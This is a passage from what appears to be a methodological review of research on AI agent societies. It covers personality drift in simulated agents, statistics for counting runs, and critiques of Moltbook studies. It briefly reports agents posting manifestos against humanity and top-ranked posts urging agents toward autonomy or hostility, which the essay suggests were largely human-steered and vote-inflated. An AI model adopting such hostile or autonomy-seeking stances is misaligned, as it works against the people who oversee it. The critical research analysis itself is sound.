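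To remove the noise, Zheng and colleagues repeated the personality test with the model always choosing its most probable answer. The difference between agents that conversed and agents with briefs only was 1.227 in Greenfield and 1.094 in Riverton, so random answering can't explain the effect. However, the agents with briefs only were certain to score zero, because they received the same prompt twice, and any 30 rounds of text could have changed some of the other agents' answers. Zheng and colleagues report no such retest for the solo agents, which would be the more informative comparison.

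Thirty rounds of activity clearly change agents' answers to an unrelated questionnaire. The researchers conclude that interaction drives this drift, but most of it also occurs when agents write alone. The direction of change also depended on the scenario. Compared with briefs alone, conversation raised extraversion and neuroticism in Greenfield and lowered agreeableness and openness in Riverton. This difference may reflect what the agents wrote about, which was the same for the solo agents.

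Conversation also had a positive average effect relative to briefs alone in five other models, ranging from 0.09 for GPT-4.1-mini to 3.13 for Qwen3-VL-32B. None of these models was tested in a solo condition, so the results show that drift is widespread but do not establish that interaction between agents causes it.

Changes in wording are better evidence of influence between agents. Zheng and colleagues asked the agents for their views in a side question every five rounds, and measured how much more their wording overlapped within groups that could talk than between groups that couldn't. In Greenfield, this difference rose from 0.059 to 0.087 when the agents conversed and stayed at about 0.025 when they wrote alone. The contrast was similar in Riverton. Part of the rise may just be vocabulary picked up in conversation.

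### Counting runs instead of agents

When agents share a history, one chance event can affect more than one of them. For example, if one agent makes a striking argument early in a run, several others may change their answers. Treating each changed answer as a separate observation would count the same event several times.

Let m be the number of agents per run and ρ the correlation between agents in the same run. Then N agents carry as much information about the average as

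N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 8 runs of 8 agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 64 / 4.5, or about 14.

| Design, with a correlation of 0.5 | Agents | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 runs of 8 | 64 | 14.2 |
| 8 runs of 16 | 128 | 15.1 |
| 16 runs of 8 | 128 | 28.4 |
| 8 runs of a million | 8 million | 16 |
| 1 run of a million | 1 million | 2 |

Doubling the number of runs doubles the information, while doubling the agents per run adds almost none. A single run is less informative than it appears in the last row, because you can't estimate from it how much runs differ.

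Zheng and colleagues make the same recommendation, but their drift scores don't support it. The estimated correlations within runs were −0.079 and 0.034 when agents conversed, and 0.129 and 0.043 when they had only briefs. The highest came from agents that never spoke to one another. Eight isolated agents can all drift separately, so higher average drift doesn't mean that agents have become dependent on one another.

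These estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of roughly 0.07 even for the eight-run conditions. They also include many pairs that had no contact, because only 12 of the 28 pairs in a run shared a brief and could talk. Counting runs rather than agents is still safer, especially because the correlation may be much higher for other outcomes, such as wording. The choice can also greatly change the strength of the evidence. For the Greenfield effect, counting agents gave a p-value below one in ten million, compared with 0.0008 when counting runs.

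Additional runs of the same model provide evidence about only that model. The evidence for a claim about language models in general also depends on how many models were tested.

### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is the best-known agent society, and it has run only once. Most of its agents use OpenClaw, a program that runs on the owner's computer and regularly prompts a model to check the forum. The owner can describe the agent's personality in a file. Within days, agents were discussing their own consciousness, promoting a lobster religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity.

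Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of this came from people. Li assumed that an agent on a schedule posts at regular intervals and that a person prompting it makes them irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, while 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5.

| Irregularity | Li's interpretation | Share of classified accounts |
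|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The percentages cover only the 9,838 of 55,932 accounts that have at least five posts. The autonomous group is therefore about 1,500 accounts, or 2.7% of the total, and the method can't classify most of the rest.

Li had no sample of agents with known human input, so the method's error rates are unknown. A few calculations show that it can easily misclassify an agent that no person is prompting.

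| Behaviour of an unprompted agent | Irregularity | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every 4 hours and posts at a random half of the checks | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Posts every 4 hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every 4 hours for eight days, with a 44-hour outage in the middle | 1.17 | Human-influenced |

In the first case, irregularity is √(1 − q), where q is the share of checks at which the agent posts. The agent must post at more than three quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. An agent that posts only when it finds something worth answering would often fail this test.

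The second case resembles a real change. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found from archived copies of the platform's instructions that Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. They also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting accounts, although their threshold was 0.7 and they counted comments as well as posts. Most of these accounts were plainly automated despite their irregular timing, because they acted every few minutes or faster, and one had a median interval of 0.012 seconds.

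The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a person can write opinions into the personality file and let the agent post them on schedule. Regular timing can at most show that nobody intervened when the agent posted. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as programmable personas whose beliefs and topics come from such files. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tested the effect of these files with 13 of their own Moltbook agents, all on automatic schedules. Changing only the personality file moved the average message from 9 words to 261, and changing only the model moved it from 92 to 216. With only one agent per configuration, small differences may be chance, but a difference this large probably isn't.

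### The outage as a natural experiment

Li checks the method mainly by using a security breach that took Moltbook offline. Owners then had to reconnect their agents, so Li expected agents with active human operators to return first. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li treats as confirmation.

This check has several problems. The overall figure doesn't match the 54.8% in the main results. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous in the days after the restart and explains that scheduled agents resumed posting before human operators did. Li counts both patterns as support, although they imply opposite orders of return.

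It is also unclear when the platform was offline. Li describes a 44-hour outage, but the stated start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, examined a public archive of the same period. Comments are missing from the archive for 41.7 hours, but 38,166 posts appear during that gap, and comments resume about 33 hours before Li's restart time. Li's own counts include 101 comments from four very active accounts on 2 February, when the platform was supposedly offline.

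Li's natural experiment does not validate the method, whether or not Moltbook was offline. If it was offline, the gap would make accounts that posted before and after it look irregular, as in the third case above. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage, so accounts from before the breach that returned early might count as human-influenced because of the outage. If Moltbook was not offline, there was no natural experiment of the kind Li describes.

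Eziz also looked for the four-hour rhythm that the schedules might produce and found almost none. This is weak evidence against Li's idea, because agents that start at different times can each keep a strict schedule without producing a common rhythm.

### Where the viral posts came from

Li traced each of six themes to the first post that contained keywords for it. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an account whose timing was in the unclear range. Li could not classify the timing of the first accounts to use "my human" or mention secret languages, but found that the platform's instructions suggested the phrase "my human".

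Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence because only four first posters could be classified. Four accounts picked at random from those Li classified would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous accounts and a 39% chance of including at least three irregular ones. The first account to use a keyword such as "existence" may also have been unrelated to the posts that later went viral.

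All six themes became rarer after the restart. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which Li interprets as a sign that it had depended on human effort. But it could also have fallen because a joke went out of fashion, or because the mix of accounts changed as the forum grew. Li attributes the large fall in "my human" to a disruption of the platform's suggestions, so even on Li's account a falling share doesn't always indicate human prompting.

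The evidence of coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected up to 5 February, and posted nearly all of them on 5 February itself. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li also cites journalists who found that an exposed database let people post as any agent, though this doesn't show which posts people wrote.

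### An emergent society with hollow interaction

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, viewed the same forum differently. They studied 27,269 agents over nine days and describe governance, an economy, tribal identities and religion emerging spontaneously. They also found that the interaction behind these was thin. Only 4.1% of interacting pairs replied in both directions, 88.8% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment, and no thread went more than four replies deep.

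These two findings are compatible if the institutions came mainly from shared training and instructions. Zhang and colleagues identified the institutions by counting keywords, which can't distinguish a working government from many models writing about government. They leave open whether the agents coordinated around shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from their training data.

Agents that rarely reply to one another can still influence one another, because an agent can read a post and imitate it without replying. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) suggests that apparent social learning on Moltbook may be a short-lived response to the text in an agent's prompt. That would still be influence between agents, but it wouldn't require them to remember one another or form relationships.

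The study's most striking safety result may also depend on human steering. The four highest-scoring posts in its data all urged agents towards autonomy or hostility, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform's ranking amplifies such content. Three of the four came from accounts in the group that Li attributes to a single operator. The top post had 730,718 votes, about 27 times the number of agents in the data, and another post on the forum included working code for voting many times at once. The scores may therefore reflect a person's voting script rather than the agents' preferences.

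Zhang and colleagues looked for human involvement and found signs of coordination in 13.7% of accounts, along with activity that peaked during American and European working hours. They take the daily rhythm as evidence that people run most agents interactively. But OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, so agents would also show this rhythm if owners switched their computers off at night.

### What later studies add

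Later work with more data supports the finding that interaction is thin. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. They also showed that platform instructions can produce what looks like a social trend. After Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, the average number of actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. A researcher who didn't know about the rule might have concluded that new agents were learning from one another to do less.

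Researchers still disagree about how to treat human input. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no human users take part in the interaction. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) says its data can't show whether an agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one, so claims about emergence should be more cautious. The second position is better supported, because no later study has supplied the labelled cases that Li's method lacks.

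Ownership records don't settle the matter either. Li cites security researchers who found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent for each of 106,916 linked X accounts, but one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography. The two counts also cover different sets of agents.

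### Controls for a society study

A researcher who controls the forum can run several copies of the whole society and compare them with these alternatives:

| Control | What the agents receive | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Population without interaction | The same instructions and schedule, but an empty forum | Similar behaviour comes from the shared model or instructions |
| Solo generation | Only their own earlier posts | Change comes from each agent's own writing |
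| Recorded feed | Posts from another run, with nobody reading their replies | Change comes from reading posts, without any response |
| Mixed models | The normal forum, with several models in known proportions | Agreement depends on agents sharing a model |

If isolated agents also invent religions, the religions are not evidence of a society. Better evidence would be each connected population settling on one religion, and different populations on different ones, while isolated agents showed no such grouping. Detecting this requires several complete runs, because some religion will always be the most common in any single population.

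A mixed population needs its own isolated baseline with the same models in the same proportions. Otherwise, a model that often writes about consciousness could change the overall mix of topics just by being present. Researchers should also report each model's change separately, to show whether the models moved towards one another or one model posted more than the rest.

Researchers should record human input from the start. Wilson and colleagues recorded the schedule, prompts, personality files and model for every agent, and did not let agents rewrite their own personality files. A larger study should also save each version of the platform's instructions and mark every post as scheduled, prompted by a person or written by a person.

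With such records, researchers could test timing methods properly. Suppose people prompt 20% of agents, and irregular timing occurs in 90% of those agents and 50% of the others. A method that flags irregular timing would catch 90% of the prompted agents, but only 31% of the agents it flagged would be prompted by people.
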